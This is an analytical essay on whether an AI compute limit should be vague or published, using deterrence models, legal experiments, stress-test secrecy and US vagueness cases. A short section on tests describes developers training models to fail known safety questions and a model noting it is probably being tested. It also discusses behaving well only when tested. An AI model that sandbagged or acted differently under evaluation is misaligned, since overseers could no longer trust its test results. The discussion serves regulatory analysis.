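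## Whether an uncertain line deters better

Anyone who plans to stop just below a limit needs to know where it is. If the authority kept it vague, a cautious developer might stay well away from anything that could count as a breach. A bolder one might reason that the limit could be higher than people think and go further than it would have dared with a published number. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out when each reaction prevails. They were thinking of laws that use words like "reasonable" and "substantial".

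### Two opposing pulls

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway chooses a level of risk, x. More risk brings it a benefit B(x), because it can run more trains or spend less on catching sparks, and it imposes expected losses L(x) on the farmers. Each extra unit of x adds less to the benefit than the one before and more to the losses. The best level for society, x*, is where one more unit would add equally to both, so that B'(x*) = L'(x*). (The prime means the rate of change.)

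If x turns out to be above the legal line, a court makes the railway pay all of L(x). If not, the railway pays nothing. It learns where the line is only after it has chosen x. Beforehand it knows F(x), the probability that the line will turn out to be below x. A railway that cares only about its average profit will maximise

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

One more unit of x changes this profit by B'(x) − F(x)L'(x) − F'(x)L(x). At the social optimum B' equals L', so the change is

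[1 − F(x*)]L'(x*) − F'(x*)L(x*).

If this is positive, the railway gains by taking more risk than is best for society (undercompliance), and if it is negative, by taking less (overcompliance).

The first term is the railway's incentive to take more risk. It equals the extra harm from one more unit of risk, multiplied by the chance that the railway escapes liability and somebody else bears that harm. The second term is its incentive to take less. Taking slightly less risk improves the railway's chance of paying nothing, which would save it the whole of L(x*). Older theories of deterrence mostly left out this second effect because they assumed that the chance of punishment depends on the police and not on how bad the offence is.

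Suppose B(x) = 10x − x²/2 and L(x) = x²/2. Then B' is 10 − x and L' is x, which are equal at x* = 5. A railway that knows the line is at 5 chooses exactly 5, since going lower reduces its profit without saving it any damages, and going higher costs it at least 12.5 in damages.

Now suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6. At x = 5 the railway would escape liability half the time, so the upward pull is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Each extra unit of x raises the chance of liability by a half, so the downward pull is 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.25. The downward pull is larger, so the railway settles at about 4.38. If the line could be anywhere between 0 and 10, the upward pull at 5 is still 2.5, but each extra unit of x raises the chance of liability by only a tenth, so the downward pull is 1.25. The railway then settles at about 5.49.

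The line averages 5 in all three cases, and only the width of the range differs. As the range widens, the railway at first stays at the bottom of it, where it can't be liable. Its choice falls to about 4.2 and then starts to rise, because avoiding all risk of liability has become too expensive. The choice is back at 5 when the range runs from 2.5 to 7.5, and it keeps rising as the range widens further. A vague line therefore restrains the railway more than an exact one only if the range is narrower than 2.5 to 7.5.

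This result depends on the jump in cost at the line. In the terms used earlier for bunching, full damages create a notch. Some courts charge violators only for the harm beyond what the law would have allowed, which creates a kink. A slight violation then costs almost nothing, so a potential violator gains little by making sure to avoid one. Calfee and Craswell show that in that case vagueness can lead only to undercompliance. In the example, the railway would choose about 5.58 if the line were between 4 and 6, and about 6.18 if it were between 0 and 10.

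It also changes the usual advice about penalties. Jeremy Bentham recommended harsher punishment where punishment is less certain, and economists turned this into a formula that doubles the fine if half of all violators escape. At x = 5, the railway would escape half the time with either range. But the penalty that brings it back to exactly 5 is about 57 percent of the harm when the range is narrow and 133 percent when it is wide. Doubling the penalty in the narrow case would push it down to 4.

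An authority that wants more caution can simply publish a lower line. If the line were published at 4.38, the railway would choose 4.38, just as it does when the line is somewhere between 4 and 6. It would also keep a profit of 34.2 instead of an average of 32.4, and nobody would have to go to court. MIRI has in effect done this by setting its limit far below the frontier. So the restraint that mild vagueness produces is not enough to justify it. A vague standard has to offer something that a lower number does not, such as a way to catch dangerous training that uses little compute.

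### When the line itself moves

In *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose a level of activity without knowing exactly where the threshold would fall, and the experimenters made its position more or less variable.

As the variability increased, activity first fell below the best level (overcompliance) and later rose above it (undercompliance), as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts. Overcompliance appeared only at low variability, so a lawmaker would have little room to exploit it.

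Two other findings give less support to using a little vagueness as a restraint. People complied less often as the threshold became more variable, and even the smallest amount of variability made individual behaviour so erratic that the threshold no longer coordinated what people did.

Erratic behaviour matters a great deal when there are only a few developers and one bad training run could be a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each guess where the line is and go right up to it, and their guesses scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the five guesses will on average be about 6.2, and with ten developers it would be about 6.5. The industry would be cautious on average, but the authority would still have to worry about its least cautious member. A published number removes this source of variation.

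Nobody appears to have replicated the Jena experiment. It supports the predicted direction of the effect, but it can't show how vague an AI law could be before the vagueness encouraged risk-taking.

### Uncertain fines and uncertain detection

The experiment that people most often cite in favour of legal uncertainty did not test uncertainty about where the line is. Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, asked 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to make 27 choices each. In every round, a student could keep 40 shekels, then worth about 8 dollars, or take 30 more at the risk of being "caught" and fined. At the end, the experimenters paid the students based on two rounds that the computer picked at random.

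Taking the extra money was always the better choice on average. With a 30 percent chance of a 50-shekel fine, for example, a student would gain 30 shekels and lose an average of 15.

The rounds differed in how much the students knew about the chance of being caught and the size of the fine. In some rounds the chance of being caught was exactly 30 percent. In others a coin toss set it at either 20 or 40 percent. In the rest it was either 20 or 40 percent, and the students had no information about which was more likely. The experimenters varied the fine in the same three ways. Each of the nine combinations came up at three levels of stakes, which gave 132 choices per combination. The table shows how many times the students took the risk.

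| Chance of being caught | Fine known | Fine set by a coin toss | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Set by a coin toss | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Two possible chances, odds unknown | 52 | 44 | 31 |

The students took the risk in 57 percent of choices when they knew the fine and the chance of being caught, and in 23 percent when both were as unclear as possible. Most of the drop came from replacing a known value with a coin toss. Hiding the odds as well reduced risk-taking further, but that difference was only marginally significant.

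Standard economic theory can't explain the drop from 75 to 60 in the first column. A coin toss between a 20 percent and a 40 percent chance of being caught is exactly a 30 percent chance, so even someone who dislikes risk should treat the two alike. The result also surprised one of the researchers, who had earlier predicted that offenders would prefer uncertain punishments because people often gamble when they face a loss. Baker and colleagues think the students saw the fine as reducing a gain, and people tend to be cautious about gains.

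In every round the students knew exactly which choice could lead to a fine, and Baker and colleagues distinguish their question from uncertainty about what the law requires. The experiment therefore gives some support to MIRI's decision not to publish a scale of penalties, and perhaps to unpredictable inspections, but none to a vague limit on training. The support is modest because the sums were small and only the words "caught" and "fine" suggested wrongdoing. The researchers warn that people may treat large risks differently.

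### Harm that nobody could pay for

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a developer may undercomply when the risk is a rare disaster, even if it can pay for all the damage. Suppose x is the probability of a disaster that always costs the same amount. The cost then appears on both sides of the condition for undercompliance and cancels out, so the developer undercomplies if 1 − F(x*) is greater than x*F'(x*), however large the cost is.

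If the best law would allow a risk of one in a million, but the authority's line could be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000, the first quantity is 0.99 and the second is 0.01, so the pull toward more risk is 99 times as strong as the pull toward less. Calfee and Craswell find undercompliance most likely when the law ought to push the risk almost to zero, which is what advocates of a ban want for superintelligence. Experts disagree about such risks by far more than a factor of 100, so a line that depended on an official's estimate of the risk could well be this vague.

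No developer could pay for a catastrophe, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay. Suppose that the railway in the example, or a developer in its place, can lose no more than 15. With a published line at 5, complying is worth 37.5. Ignoring the law altogether means choosing x = 10, which brings a benefit of 50 and a loss of 15, leaving 35, so the developer complies.

If the line is somewhere between 4 and 6, the most a developer can expect from being careful is 32.4. That is less than the 35 it can expect from ignoring the law, so it ignores the law and goes to 10. The same mild vagueness made the developer more careful when it could pay for all the harm. Here it makes the developer stop complying, because being careful has become less profitable while ignoring the law is worth as much as before.

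This reversal happens only if the largest possible loss is between 12.5 and about 17.6. Even the published line fails to deter the developer if the loss is smaller, and a mildly vague line deters it again if the loss is larger. But an AI authority might easily have penalties just strong enough to make an exact limit work.

Officials may also be less willing to punish when the law is vague. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), participants acted as judges who saw only imperfect evidence of whether someone had stolen. They were less likely to punish when the evidence was poor and the fine was high, and they were far more concerned about punishing an innocent person than about letting a guilty one go. A 2015 paper with the same title adds a theoretical model in which potential violators and judges respond to each other.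 In such a setting, a higher fine can weaken deterrence because violators expect judges to be less willing to punish.

A similar experiment by Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, had only partly similar results. People punished less often when the evidence was weaker, but the size of the penalty did not affect how often they punished. Potential violators also responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its size. Doubt made judges hesitate in both experiments, though the results conflict on whether harsh penalties do too. Both experiments tested doubt about the facts, but doubt about the meaning of the law seems likely to have a similar effect, especially if the penalties include sabotage or air strikes, as they do in MIRI's draft.

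Suppose that in the original example, where the penalty equals the harm, officials punish only half of the breaches they find. The developer still stops at a published line of 5, because even half the usual penalty exceeds its gain from crossing. If the line is vague, the developer takes more risk than before.

| Where the line may be | Penalty equals the harm | Officials punish half of breaches | Developer can lose at most 15 |
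|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Anywhere from 4 to 6 | 4.38 | 5.16 | 10 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 10 | 5.49 | 6.67 | 8.5 |

The numbers in the table are the levels of risk that the developer chooses. They depend on the invented figures, and with a much weaker penalty the exact line would fail to deter as well. In this example, though, the developer would lose so much more than it gained by crossing a published line that enforcement could weaken somewhat without leading to more risk. With a vague line, any weakness in enforcement immediately leads to more risk.

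Some actors might not be deterred by either kind of line. If a training run costs 1 billion dollars and its developer expects the model to be worth 100 billion, the developer will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 99 percent. For a company or government that expects to win everything, the figure is higher still. The authority then has to interrupt the run before it finishes. An exact limit is more useful for this, since an inspector can act as soon as the run passes it.

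States differ from the railway in their attitude to risk. Calfee and Craswell show that dislike of risk strengthens the tendency to overcomply, so a government that is terrified of sabotage or war might keep well away from a vague line. But a government that thinks it is losing an AI race may expect losses whether it stops or continues. Baker and colleagues describe earlier research in which most people preferred a 25 percent chance of losing four times as much to a certain loss. Leaders who think this way might gamble on a vague line, and an authority could not easily tell in advance which governments would.

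### What lawyers do to a vague line

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), the legal scholars Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov argue that legal uncertainty can reduce a firm's profits, leave them unchanged or increase them, though businesses usually complain that it hurts them.

The railway example shows how vagueness can be harmful. The railway makes a profit of 37.5 with a known line at 5. Its average profit falls to 32.4 if the line is somewhere between 4 and 6, and to 31.6 if it is somewhere between 0 and 10. By contrast, a firm that cares only about averages is no worse off if a certain fine of 100 becomes an even chance of 0 or 200.

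A firm can gain from uncertainty about a fine if it learns the amount before it commits to a project. If the project is worth 10 and the fine is certain to be 12, the firm stays out. If the fine is equally likely to be 2 or 22, and the firm learns which before it starts, it goes ahead half the time and makes 8 each time. The average fine is still 12, but uncertainty has made the firm richer and the forbidden project more common. A frontier developer with good contacts in government might be able to find out in advance, while a university laboratory would have to guess.

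An authority that uses vague standards to deter developers should not judge its success by how much they complain, because the firms that lose most may be small ones that were never dangerous.

Raskolnikov also argues that legal advice erodes the effect of uncertainty over time, because lawyers see how officials treat one client and use it to advise the next. In the example, suppose that the line is at 5 and that everyone initially believes it is between 4 and 6. If advice halves the width of that range every year, the railway's choice goes from 4.38 to 4.5 after one year, 4.75 after two and 4.88 after three. By then it is close to the 5 that the railway would have chosen under a published line, but the railway has also spent money on lawyers.

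Advice can also make a developer more careful for a while. If the line could initially be anywhere from 0 to 10, advice that narrows the range to between 4 and 6 lowers the railway's choice from 5.49 to 4.38. The effect of advice therefore depends on how vague the law was at first, and only the restraint that comes from mild vagueness is sure to fade.

An AI authority would decide few cases, which might slow developers in learning where the line is. But every large developer would study each case closely. The American and Chinese governments would be members of the Council in MIRI's draft, so they could tell their own companies roughly where the line was without waiting for a ruling, while companies in other countries would remain uncertain. The authority could preserve the uncertainty by deciding similar cases differently, but that would be unfair to the people it punished.

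### Making people think about the law's purpose

The discussion so far assumes that developers consider only the penalty for a breach. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, defends vague standards on a different ground in *Inducing Moral Deliberation* (2010). A driver can obey a speed limit by watching the speedometer, but has to look at the road to judge what speed is safe. Shiffrin argues that standards such as "good faith" make people ask what the law is for and how it applies to their own situation. She thinks this deliberation is good for citizens and for democracy, although her subtitle refers only to the "occasional virtues of fog".

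The case for an uncertain line is plausible in AI. Suppose engineers discover a method that makes training ten times as efficient. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they can lawfully use it to train a much more capable model, and nobody in the company has to ask whether that is safe. If the law forbids "unreasonably dangerous training", somebody in the company has to ask. The engineers also know more about their model than any inspector could learn from a count of operations.

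But a company, unlike a single conscientious citizen, may have its legal department predict what the authority would decide instead of asking whether a model is dangerous. That prediction requires no moral reflection. Competition also discourages a company from judging its own model too dangerous, because it would lose business to companies that judged theirs acceptable.

Thinking about the purpose of a commitment may also lead people to weaken it. Anthropic justified dropping its pledge to pause with an argument about what the pledge was for. A company bound by a fixed legal limit could not have used that argument, sincere or not, to keep training.

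There is little experimental evidence on Shiffrin's argument. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, asked people to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were detailed or general, whether the instructions mentioned good faith, and whether participants expected a review of their work, testing all eight combinations. Because people could edit in several ways and to different degrees, the experimenters could measure how well they worked separately from whether they complied.

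People performed better on an editing task when their instructions were detailed rather than vague. Boussalis and colleagues limit this finding to tasks like editing, where people need information and guidance. A university laboratory that wants to know whether its next experiment is lawful probably needs such guidance. A frontier developer may need it less, since it often understands the danger better than the authority does. People also gain nothing by editing badly, whereas a developer racing to build the most powerful AI can gain by complying badly.

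In *Norms as Obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2024) tested whether people weigh up a legal norm at all. Participants in their online experiment decided how to divide money without knowing all the payoffs, though they could find them out. Some were given an authoritative norm to follow. According to a summary by UniDistance, a Swiss distance-learning university, people complied at a high rate whether the norm required generosity or selfishness, and having a norm made them search less for information that would serve their own interests.

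This favors a published limit, because it suggests that many people would obey one without calculating the chance of getting caught. It also partly confirms Shiffrin's worry, since people followed a selfish norm about as readily as a generous one. If engineers behave the same way, they might obey a limit of 10^24 FLOP and also stop asking whether a run just below it is safe. But the participants were individuals dividing small sums, with no shareholders and no competitors who might ignore the norm.

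## Publishing the line but concealing the test

An authority can publish an exact limit without telling developers how it will check compliance. Police forces do this when they post a speed limit and hide the cameras. The students in Baker, Harel and Kugler's experiment took fewer risks when they did not know their chance of getting caught, which is some reason to think that publishing the limit and hiding the test deters better than full disclosure. But hiding the test can also backfire, and some tests are so closely tied to the law that an authority cannot hide the test without hiding the law too.

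### Ten patrols on a hundred miles

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) worked out when police should hide their positions. Suppose a road is 100 miles long, the police can watch 10 miles of it, and the fine for speeding is 100. If drivers don't know where the police are, a driver who speeds over any one mile has a 10 percent chance of being fined and pays 10 on average. A driver who gains 5 a mile from speeding will therefore obey the limit on the whole road. If the police announced their positions, the same driver would slow down for 10 miles and speed over the other 90.

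If a driver gains 15 a mile, it is better to announce the patrols. Hidden patrols don't deter this driver anywhere, because the gain exceeds the expected fine of 10 a mile. Announced patrols at least deter the driver on the 10 miles where a fine is certain. In general, if police watch G of Z miles and the fine is K, hidden patrols deter a driver on every mile when the gain per mile is below GK/Z, while announced patrols deter the driver on the G watched miles whenever the gain is below K.

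The police can do better still by announcing only part of the truth. If they say that all their patrols are somewhere on a particular stretch of 66 miles, the chance of a fine there rises to just over 15 percent. Even the driver who gains 15 then obeys the limit on those 66 miles and speeds only on the other 34. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, use similar reasoning to explain why police sometimes concentrate their efforts in short bursts, and show that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

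Lazear's main subject was school exams. He recommends telling students who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires, because they resemble the drivers who gain 15. Applicants for American citizenship, for example, can study all 128 possible civics questions, and an officer asks up to 20 of them.

The case for announcing inspections is weaker for AI training than for speeding, because a developer can move a forbidden training run to a site that won't be inspected. A driver who slows down for an announced patrol can't make up the lost speeding on another stretch of road, but a developer that knows which 10 of 100 sites inspectors will visit can train its model at one of the other 90. Announcing the visits would therefore prevent almost no forbidden runs. Hidden visits would catch a tenth of them even if they deterred nobody, and inspectors can stop the runs they catch. Announcing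 does not have this weakness when inspectors can watch every site that matters. MIRI's plan would place resident inspectors in registered data centres, so hidden searches would mostly matter for small clusters outside the register.

The New START treaty of 2010 between the United States and Russia combined a published limit with unpredictable checks. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors named the base only after arriving in the country. At ten of these inspections, they could choose a missile and count its warheads. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks a year would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one such missile within a year and a 96 percent chance within three years, but would have found none if the owner had known which missiles the inspectors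 would choose.

Because of the consensus rule in MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would know in advance about an inspection of their own sites, while smaller countries might not.

### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The best-documented case of a regulator hiding its test comes from banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has run a yearly stress test, in which it describes an imaginary recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. The more a bank would lose, the more capital it must hold, meaning owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Fed published the recession scenario before each test, but for years it gave only a broad description of the models. From 2019 it released some equations and showed how the models treated made-up loan portfolios, but kept much of the detail secret.

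In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, explained why the Fed did not fully disclose its stress test model. With full disclosure, he said, banks would take risks "in areas not well-captured by the stress test". If the model treated two kinds of loan alike when one was much riskier, banks could hold more of the riskier kind and still pass. The banks replied that even their best efforts to prepare could end in an unexpected and costly failure. A bank that fears this may refuse sound loans. There is some indirect evidence for this worry, since uncertainty about new mortgage rules seems to have made banks lend less.

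In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) weigh these two dangers in a formal model. A bank can choose a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows how badly the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but if it fails the regulator's test, it must switch to the safe one at a cost.

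Invented numbers make their argument easier to follow. Suppose a risky loan is worth anywhere from −50 to +50 to society, with every value equally likely. The bank knows the value, but earns 10 from any loan that passes the regulator's test. If the loan fails, the bank loses 10 and society neither gains nor loses. The regulator's model passes the worst loans 25 percent of the time, loans worth zero 50 percent, and the best loans 75 percent.

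If the regulator reveals the model's verdict in advance, the bank makes every loan that will pass, including the bad ones, and society gains 4.2 per loan on average. If the verdict is secret, the bank needs at least an even chance of passing to make the risk worthwhile. It therefore makes only loans worth zero or more, and the average gain doubles to 8.3.

If failure costs the bank 30 instead of 10, the bank needs a 75 percent chance of passing to make a loan. Only the best loan has that chance, so the bank stops lending when the test is secret. But the regulator can make the test easier. If loans worth zero pass 75 percent of the time, the bank again makes all the loans that are good for society and no others.

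| Situation | Verdict revealed | Verdict secret |
|---|---|---|
| Failure costs the bank 10 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Failure costs the bank 30 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Failure costs the bank 30, easier test | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| Half the banks don't mind failing, half won't risk it | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Their main result is that a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better with secrecy than with full disclosure, because an easier test corrects the banks' excessive caution. Disclosure may be better if something else fixes the pass mark, or if the regulator has to apply one pass mark to very different banks, as in the last row, where no single pass mark suits both groups.

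Sometimes the best policy is partial disclosure. The regulator names a few assets that are certain to pass and says nothing about the rest, which makes the bank warier of them. The drawback is that the bank will buy the named assets even when it knows they are bad. Leitner and Williams expect this policy to suit banks with a strong appetite for risk, and developers racing to build the most powerful AI have that appetite. But it works best when even the worst asset does limited harm, an assumption that people who fear superintelligence would reject.

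An AI authority with that fear couldn't readily make its test easier either. It might not mind, since excess caution would harm it much less than a catastrophe. So under the model, such an authority has a fairly strong reason to conceal its test, provided that developers know more about the danger than inspectors do and are afraid of failing.

Another warning in the paper applies to the Fed's policy of showing how its models treat made-up portfolios. Banks might copy the portfolios that do well, because they can predict the result, and the same shock could then hurt them all. AI developers that copied an approved example would likewise share its hidden faults.

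### How the banks got the models published

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate models that outsiders can't verify may cause banks to misallocate resources. Leitner and Williams assume in their model that everyone knows how noisy the regulator's estimate is, but nobody outside the Fed knew how noisy the real models were.

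In December 2024 banking groups sued the Fed over its stress test. According to a statement from their side in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the test violated due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how American agencies make rules. The statement also blamed secrecy for volatile capital requirements and more expensive credit.

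In two proposals issued on 24 October 2025, the Fed asked the public to comment on its models and the 2026 scenarios, and proposed to do the same for future scenarios and major changes to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, who complained that the Board had done little before her appointment despite "the growing threat of litigation". While the Fed reviewed the comments, it ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models. It also left banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

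The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* adds that the Fed will average each bank's last two results from 2028, and that it expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on the total. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility. On 3 December the banking groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

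Nobody yet knows whether Tarullo was right about gaming, because the first test under the new rules will be in 2027. The outcome also doesn't show that secrecy failed to control risk, since the banks' objections were largely legal. But the banks had a stronger case than a driver who objects to hidden cameras, because the Fed's model determined how much capital each bank had to hold. Even a bank with perfect records of its own loans couldn't calculate what the law required of it.

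### Exam questions in the training data

AI developers usually measure their models with benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems, many of which are public. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A high score could therefore partly reflect memory, and OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

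OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It could find these faults only because it could read the tests. If the benchmark's makers had kept everything secret, models would not have memorised the answers, but the faults might have lasted much longer.

Disclosing the questions could do more damage in a safety test, where the developer wants a low score. Suppose an authority licenses a model only if it cannot answer hard questions about making a pathogen. A developer that has the questions can train the model to get only those wrong and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. New questions on the same subject would probably reveal this.

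The limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was public, and so was the laboratory test. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the test and turn their emission controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. After American regulators exposed this in 2015, they kept the same limit and announced additional tests under ordinary driving conditions. An official said manufacturers did not need to know what those tests were.

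An authority testing an AI model may have to hide the test from the model as well as from the developer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass even if its developer had never seen the questions.

### Honest applicants guess wrong too

Computer scientists call a more general version of this problem strategic classification. An institution uses a formula to sort people, for example into good and bad borrowers, and the people change their data to get a better result. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that hiding the formula to prevent this can lead to more wrong decisions. They call the increase in errors the price of opacity, and give a condition under which it is always positive.

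Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points with cosmetic changes, such as moving debts between accounts. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score of at least 50 can reach it and nobody else can. The bank makes no mistakes because it has allowed for the gaming.

If the bank keeps the cutoff of 60 secret, applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 have to guess it. Some guess too low and don't raise their scores enough, while others guess too high and give up. If their guesses are spread evenly between 50 and 70, the bank wrongly rejects three-quarters of these applicants. With 100 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that means 7 or 8 mistakes, compared with none under a published cutoff. Lowering the secret cutoff to 50 would help, as the easier test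 did in Leitner and Williams's model. The bank would then accept all the good borrowers, but also 2 or 3 bad ones who had raised their scores.

A published cutoff gives the perfect result only if the bank knows exactly how many points people can add by gaming. If some could add 30 points and others none, it would make mistakes either way. An AI authority would have only a rough idea of how far a developer could disguise a model, so for the largest developers this argument for openness is weaker than it first appears. It is stronger for university laboratories, which might abandon harmless projects because they could not tell how the authority's formula would rate them.

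### What an authority can keep to itself

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished between conduct rules, for how the public should behave, and decision rules, for how officials should respond. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, consider when a state may obscure decision rules. They acknowledge the objection that there seems to be no reason to hide a law that is just and efficient. One of their answers is that bankruptcy law is meant to help people who can't repay their debts, but lawmakers don't want borrowers to count on that help when they take out a loan.

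The margin of error that an inspector allows is a decision rule of this type. If the authority published it, a developer could work out how large a breach would probably escape enforcement. Keeping the margin secret does not disadvantage a developer that intends to obey, because the limit stays the same.

But an authority that conceals how it counts operations is hiding part of the law, even if it publishes a precise limit. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^23 to generate its training data. If the authority won't say whether the data generation counts, the developer can't tell whether it has broken a limit of 10^24.

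A reasonable standard is that a developer with complete records of its own work should be able to tell from the published text whether it has complied. The authority may then hide which sites it will visit, when it will visit them, which chips' records it will examine and how its intelligence sources work, but it must publish the limit, the method of counting and the definition of a cluster. By this standard, the Fed kept too much of its old models secret.

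Tests of what a model can do are harder to classify. The authority could publish the subject of the test, the pass mark and the questions from earlier years, and hide only the next set of questions. A developer could then build its own version of the test, but it would still be unsure of the result if its model scored near the pass mark. A model that can answer half of all possible questions will get about 40 to 60 right on a test of 100. A longer hidden test leaves less to luck, because with 1,000 questions the range narrows to between 47 and 53 percent.

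Publishing the questions afterwards would let outsiders look for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. If the authority also deposited a sealed copy before each test, it could not quietly change the questions to suit the result it wanted. The authority would need new questions for each test, but that would probably be manageable if it tested only a few frontier models a year.

Hiding the test questions from the American and Chinese governments would be harder, because both would sit on the Council that supervises the testers. New START avoided this problem by letting each side choose which of the other's missiles to inspect. American experts could likewise write the tests for Chinese models and choose which Chinese sites to search, and Chinese experts could do the same for American models and sites. But the searches would be a surprise only if both governments gave up the right to approve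 each one in advance.

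## How vague standards permit arbitrary enforcement

A developer that has kept to a published limit has little to fear from a surprise search, because inspectors will check its records against the same number it followed. A vague limit protects compliant developers much less. Suppose the law forbids "unreasonably dangerous training" and the authority has quarrelled with one of ten developers. Officials can target that developer, search its work for something unusual, such as a new training method or weak security, and only then decide that this made the training unreasonably dangerous.

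Officials can also apply a vague standard's new meaning to past conduct. If an authority lowered a numerical limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 and punished runs that had ended before the change, everyone would see that it had changed the law. Under a vague standard, officials could say that those runs had always been unreasonable.

To show that a decision is unfair, a developer needs something to compare it with. In the 1880s San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to have the consent of its board of supervisors, and the ordinance contained no criteria for consent. The board refused about 200 Chinese owners and accepted all but one of about 80 others. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) the Supreme Court called this discrimination, and the figures were so lopsided that the Court didn't have to work out what the criteria should have been. An AI authority would decide too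 few cases for its refusals to show bias this clearly. If it had four applications, two from each of two rival blocs, and refused two at random, it would refuse both from one particular bloc one time in six.

A vague law also affects people who never come before the authority. A university laboratory might plan a harmless experiment worth 200,000 dollars to it, but see a 3 percent chance that officials will disagree and impose costs of 10 million. The expected cost is 300,000 dollars, so the laboratory drops the experiment. It cannot appeal, because the authority has made no decision. Another laboratory, whose director knows the officials, might put the chance at 1 percent, for an expected cost of 100,000 dollars, and go ahead.

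### American vagueness cases

American courts can strike down a law for being too vague, because the Constitution requires due process of law before the government takes away anyone's liberty or property. They reason that people cannot tell what a vague law forbids and that officials can enforce it as they please.

*Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) concerned a Florida ordinance against vagrants, who included "habitual loafers", "common night walkers" and anyone who strolled about without a lawful purpose. Police stopped two white women and two Black men who were driving to a nightclub, and charged them with "prowling by auto". The officers said the car had stopped near a used-car lot that had been broken into several times, and denied that race influenced the arrests. Almost everyone strolls about without a purpose at some time, so the ordinance let the police choose whom to arrest.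 The Court objected to this discretion and to the lack of fair notice.

A California statute, as a state court had interpreted it, required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man who often went for walks, about 15 times in less than two years. He was prosecuted twice and convicted once. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court objected that the statute did not define what identification was sufficient, which left each officer to decide. The Court considered guidelines for the police even more important than notice to the public.

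A 1992 Chicago ordinance required police to disperse any group of loiterers that seemed to include a gang member, and to arrest those who stayed. It defined loitering as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose". In three years the police issued more than 89,000 dispersal orders and made more than 42,000 arrests. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999) because whether a purpose is apparent depends on the officer watching. Internal police guidelines confined enforcement to certain undisclosed areas, but the Court found this insufficient because someone arrested elsewhere could not use the guidelines as a defence.

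In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), vague wording determined the length of a prison sentence. A felon caught with a gun faced at least 15 years, instead of at most ten, if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any felony that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government wanted to count Samuel Johnson's conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under earlier rulings, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine a typical instance of the crime and estimate its risk. After trying to make this test workable in four cases since 2007, the Court struck down the clause as unconstitutionally vague.

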